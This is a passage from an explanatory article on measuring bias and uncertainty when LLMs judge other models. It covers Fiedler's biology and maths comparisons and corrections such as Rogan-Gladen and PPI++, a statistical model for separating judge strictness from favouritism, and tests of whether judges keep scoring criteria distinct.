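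This can even reverse a comparison, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice biology questions. A judge, Mistral Large, read their reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Gemma was more accurate (76.6% against 71.8%), but the judge approved only 74.6% of Gemma's correct answers, compared with 98.8% of Qwen's.

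| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy | +4.8 points | |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates from Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with Qwen's error rates made the result much worse. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but *J* was only 0.09 for Gemma, so the interval was too wide to be useful.

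The last method, PPI++, starts from a player's success rate on a sample labelled with the correct answers. It then adjusts this figure by a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rates on new and labelled cases:

estimate = labelled success rate + λ × (pass rate on new cases − pass rate on labelled cases)

The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. When the judge is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the labels. In biology, it identified the right winner but still exaggerated Gemma's lead threefold.

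Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each player and the difference between players. A small difference is reassuring, but the correction can still be wrong. In mathematics, the two players' *J* values did not differ significantly, yet correcting with Qwen's error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was actually 0.3 points ahead.

Separate labels for every player are expensive, especially if developers keep producing new versions. But the role-play judge overrated the models trained on its scores, which suggests that a judge's old error rates are least reliable for new versions.

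### Telling favouritism from strictness

Two judges may disagree because one is stricter, because one favours certain players, or by chance. A single agreement figure can't distinguish these causes. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* mentions judges' preferences for their own model family, long replies, and certain styles or keywords. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a longer paper from the same institute, presents a statistical model that estimates such effects together.

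The model treats each score as a sum of separate parts:

score tendency = overall average + judge's leniency + player's quality + effect of this judge with this player

Thresholds then convert the total into a grade, for example from 1 to 10. Researchers can add terms for the difficulty of each question or the length of the reply. The method gives a range of plausible values for each part, so a small or noisy sample produces a wide range instead of a falsely precise answer.

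Only the last part of the sum can reveal favouritism. In this example with invented scores, judge A and player A come from one model family, and judge B and player B from another.

| Scored by | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8 | 6 |
| Judge B | 7 | 7 |
| People | 8 | 7 |

Both judges give an average of 7, so neither is stricter than the other. Judge A puts player A two points ahead, while judge B puts the players level. These scores alone don't show whether judge A favours its own family, judge B favours its own, or both do. People put player A one point ahead, which suggests that each judge favours the player from its own family by about one point. CrucibleBench would likewise need people and judges from several families to label the same messages to explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro fell.

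Judging a model from the same family does not always produce this bias. In Fiedler's biology test, a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, approved only 74.6% of the correct answers from its relative Gemma 3, but 97.5% of Qwen's. In AgentJudgeBench, GPT-5.4 may have scored its own plans too high, but only on the order of tool calls. Verma and colleagues noticed this after the fact and could not rule out other explanations.

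The statistical model can also show whether disagreement is worth fixing. In one example, Dubois and colleagues simulated graders whose agreement was worse than chance. Agreement was much higher once they removed each grader's average strictness. A researcher could correct that kind of disagreement by adjusting the scores, whereas random disagreement would require more verdicts or a better judge. All of their examples use simulated data, so they show what the method can detect, not how common each bias is.

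If a judge scores several qualities, as in SOTOPIA and CrucibleBench, researchers can also check whether it treats them as separate. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) asked four judges to compare chatbot replies on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall verdict. The five scores explained about 74% of the variation in overall verdicts for GPT-4o-mini, but only about 10% to 13% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning turned off. Most of the five scores also ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order, with correlations above 0.93.

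Neither result proves that the judges ignored their instructions. The judges were told to decide how much each quality mattered for each question, so a formula with fixed weights would miss some legitimate variation. A better chatbot may also be better at nearly everything. Researchers could settle the second point by planting errors. If they made a reply less polite without changing its facts, a judge that separates the qualities would lower the reply's score for style but not for correctness.
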